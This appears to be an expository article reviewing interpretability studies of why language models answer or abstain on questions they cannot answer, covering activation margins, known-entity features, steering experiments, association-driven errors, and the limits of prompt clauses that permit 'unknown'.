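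Nguyen and colleagues tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 3,000 questions. A third of the questions came from KUQ, which includes questions with no definitive answer, and the rest came from SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue. In 97.6% of cases, the margin correctly indicated whether the model would answer or abstain in its full reply.

On average, the margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.81, so the models' activations contained information about answerability. But the models still leaned toward an answer on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. They also leaned toward abstaining on about 29% of the answerable questions, so a clause that lowered every margin would prevent some invented answers but also suppress some good ones.

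The margin is a sum of contributions from the model's components. These are attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, which process the information at each word:

Δ(*x*) = κ(*x*) + *v*₁(*x*) + *v*₂(*x*) + … + *v*ₖ(*x*)

Each *v* is one component's contribution, and κ covers the small remainder. To find the important components, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each promising one. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then added pressure to open every gate and, separately, to close every gate. A component counted as important if its gate resisted the pressure. Across the ten models, the share of important components ranged from 2.0% to 11.8%, with a median of 5.2%.

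The running total favored an answer through roughly the first 80% of the layers, even on unanswerable questions where the model eventually abstained. It then turned sharply toward abstention. When the model answered an unanswerable question, this late correction was too weak. Components that the researchers call commitment-promoting also tended to come earlier than abstention-promoting ones, and outnumbered them in all ten models at 60% of the way through the layers.

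When the components that promote abstention were strengthened up to threefold, the models leaned toward answering 20% of unanswerable questions, down from 30%. But they also leaned toward abstaining on 42% of answerable questions, up from 32%.

The names of the two groups are somewhat misleading. Removing the commitment-promoting components should have made the models abstain more often, but it switched 31.7% of the questions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. The labels depend on whether a component contributes more to the margin on answerable or unanswerable questions. A component that pushes toward an answer on both can count as abstention-promoting if it pushes harder on the unanswerable ones. The running total is therefore better evidence for the weak late correction than the number of components in each group.

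Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the separate contributions. It was 12.2 points more accurate than the margin for deciding whether to answer or abstain, and it cut needless abstentions from 32% to 13%. The separate contributions evidently contain information about answerability that the model loses when it adds them up.

The study compared questions instead of prompts, so it didn't measure what a clause changes in these components. Ling and colleagues found that adding an "Unknown" option mainly raised that word's probability in the last layers of one model.

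### When a name is familiar but the fact is missing

In 2025, Anthropic researchers described on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread how a familiar name can prevent Claude 3.5 Haiku from abstaining. They studied features, which are patterns in the model's activations that correspond to recognizable concepts. When asked to say in one word which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologized and replied that it could find no record of him.

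A group of "can't answer" features was active by default. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed this group, and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers switched on the known-answer features while asking about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

This mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a person but lacks the requested fact. When asked to name a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, which he did not write. Some of the known-name features were weakly active, and the model declined to answer when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked about the less famous Josh Batson.

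Anthropic's researchers caution that they found only part of the mechanism. They had to change the features far beyond their normal levels to get clear effects, and switching on the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) had already found related features in Google's Gemma 2 2B. Strengthening a feature for unknown names made the model decline almost every question, including one about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the feature for known names reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent an answer.

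Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found the opposite in Qwen3-1.7B, which answered by default. The test used 784 factual questions, and the model abstained only on those about events after its training data ended, nearly all of which mentioned a year. It answered all 296 questions about earlier facts and got 156 wrong. The year in the question seems to have triggered its abstentions, which nearly always began "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023".

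Kazei then steered the model toward abstaining on 30 questions that it had answered wrongly. When the steering was strong enough, 97% of the replies began with typical refusal wording, but only 30% were refusals, and the others went on to give an answer. Supplying the opening words for the model, without changing its activations, had about the same effect. A search for phrases such as "As of my knowledge" would therefore greatly overcount this model's abstentions.

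Steering the other way turned most of the model's refusals into wrong answers and left nearly all of its correct answers intact. The direction controlled how the reply began but did not supply the facts the model lacked.

Some models represent unfamiliar names differently from familiar ones but still almost never abstain. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters on famous, obscure and invented people and places. Probes of the models' internal activations separated the famous names from the invented ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.99. But an audit of 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of them about obscure or invented people, found only two refusals and one hedged answer.

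The prompt called for one sentence and contained no permission clause, so the experiment doesn't show how many of these inventions a clause could have prevented. Recognizing a name was also different from having reliable facts about the person. A probe could detect familiarity almost perfectly even in the smallest model, yet under strict grading that model didn't describe any of the 42 famous athletes correctly all five times, and the largest model did so for 19.

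### Errors that resemble correct recall

A clause permitting "unknown" is less able to prevent a wrong answer that comes from something the model learned. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama was born in Honolulu, but his name and Chicago often appear together in training text, so the model has a strong association to draw on.

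Cheang and colleagues identified such errors by blocking the path that carries information about the person to the end of the prompt. They counted an error as associated with the person if the block changed the model's prediction more than it did for the average correct answer. This was true of 1,406 of Llama 3 8B's 8,787 errors. The name had less influence on the others, as when the model guessed a birthplace for someone it had little information about.

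| Type of error | How well existing methods separated it from correct answers (AUROC) | Refusals after training to refuse this type |
|---|---|---|
| Associated with the person | 0.48–0.69 | 33% |
| Not associated | 0.86–0.93 | 82% |

The researchers' sorting method required both associated errors and correct answers to depend strongly on the name, so some similarity between them was inevitable. But the two also looked alike in parts of the activations that the sorting did not use. If a model can't tell them apart after training, one sentence in a prompt is unlikely to enable it to.

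Answers about well-known people were wrong less often, but a larger share of the errors were associated errors, which are hard to detect. The total error rate fell from 95% for the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia to 48% for the most-viewed, while associated errors rose from 1% to 14% of all answers.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found a similar benefit of fame in larger commercial models. When they had to choose between two scientists, they made fewer mistakes if the wrong one was more famous. In one setting, Claude erred in 17.4% of these cases and 34.2% of the others. The paper attributes the mistakes to specific links, such as between a person and an award, that override the decisive detail in the question. A simple preference for the more familiar name therefore doesn't explain the mistakes.

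Sometimes the model gives a wrong answer even though it has learned the correct fact. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls a wrong answer a "semantic illusion" if the same model can answer the question correctly when it is reworded, or even when it is repeated word for word. It reserves "confabulation" for cases where the model lacks the knowledge. Asking again in different words can expose a semantic illusion without any outside source.

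### Three reasons a clause can fail

These studies suggest three different failures, which call for different remedies:

| Failure | Example | Can a clause fix it? | Other remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has a signal of doubt but doesn't act on it | Llama 3.1 8B's answer to the impossible license-plate problem | Often | A classifier that reads the activations, or training |
| The model has no useful signal of doubt, because the false answer rests on something familiar | Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer about Karpathy | Rarely | Retrieval or an independent check |
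| The model abstains in response to a surface pattern | Qwen3-1.7B's refusals of questions about recent years | It may change how often the model abstains, but not whether it abstains on the right questions | Training on the model's actual errors |

A clause permitting "unknown" works best when the model has an internal signal of uncertainty but answers anyway. The model can already distinguish many of the questions it should decline, and the clause makes it more likely to abstain. This fits the large gains when a passage lacks the answer. However, the uncertainty signal is imperfect, so the clause also suppresses correct answers, as it did for GPT-5 mini on PopQA. The clause also can't help if the output format has no place for "unknown".

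If a false answer looks the same as a true one in the model's activations, a more strongly worded instruction won't make the model uncertain about it. A confidence threshold won't catch it either, because the model's confidence is likely to be high. Hintsanen argues on similar grounds that instructions to abstain are unreliable when the model's self-assessment is also faulty, and that something outside the model should check its answers. However, Hintsanen's own filter let through errors that the models repeated consistently. Retrieval adds new evidence, but this helps only if the documents are correct and the model uses them.

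The evidence for surface patterns is less direct, because Kazei changed the activations and opening words instead of adding a clause. A clause could still have the same effect, making the model write "I don't know" whenever a question looks a certain way. This would fit Moon's result for OLMo 3 7B, which abstained on most questions but got all the others wrong. A model could also produce this result by wrongly estimating which answers it has learned, so the replies alone don't show the cause.

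Training can teach a model to abstain more often on questions it would get wrong. Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions that earlier versions had answered confidently but wrongly. In Kazei's tests, Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it could not answer correctly, compared with about a third for Qwen3-1.7B. A probe of Llama's activations was also 25 percentage points better than the question text alone at predicting whether its PopQA answers would be right, compared with 4 points for Qwen. The models differ in many other ways, so Meta's training is only a plausible explanation for these differences.

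### From small open models to the strongest ones

Apart from Claude 3.5 Haiku, all the models whose activations these studies examined were open and had at most 35 billion parameters. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a small, fast model that Anthropic has since replaced with much stronger ones. Outside researchers can't repeat most of this work on the leading commercial models because they can't access those models' activations.

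Size may matter less than training. Nguyen and colleagues found similar components in models with 27 and 35 billion parameters, and their classifier again made better decisions than the margin. But results differ between models and methods. Xiros and colleagues found that steering changed abstention in two Qwen models but not in Gemma 4 31B or Llama 3.1 8B, although steering worked in the much smaller Gemma 2 2B in other studies. Claude's default was to abstain, while Qwen3-1.7B's was to answer. A circuit or direction found in one model may therefore not exist in GPT-6 Astra or a current Claude model.

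Models also differ in their replies. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which tested whether models recognize people and projects, found that one group often declined to describe little-known names, while another always produced a confident biography. A clause permitting "unknown" can change more replies in the second group, but only if those models can recognize that a name is unfamiliar.

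A developer can look for the three failures in a closed model without seeing its activations. If a clause replaces wrong answers with abstentions and leaves most correct ones in place, the model probably had a usable signal of doubt. If the model keeps giving the same wrong answer when asked repeatedly with the clause, but stops when given a reliable document, a false association is more likely. If changing an irrelevant detail, such as the year mentioned in the question, changes whether the model abstains, it is probably following a surface pattern.
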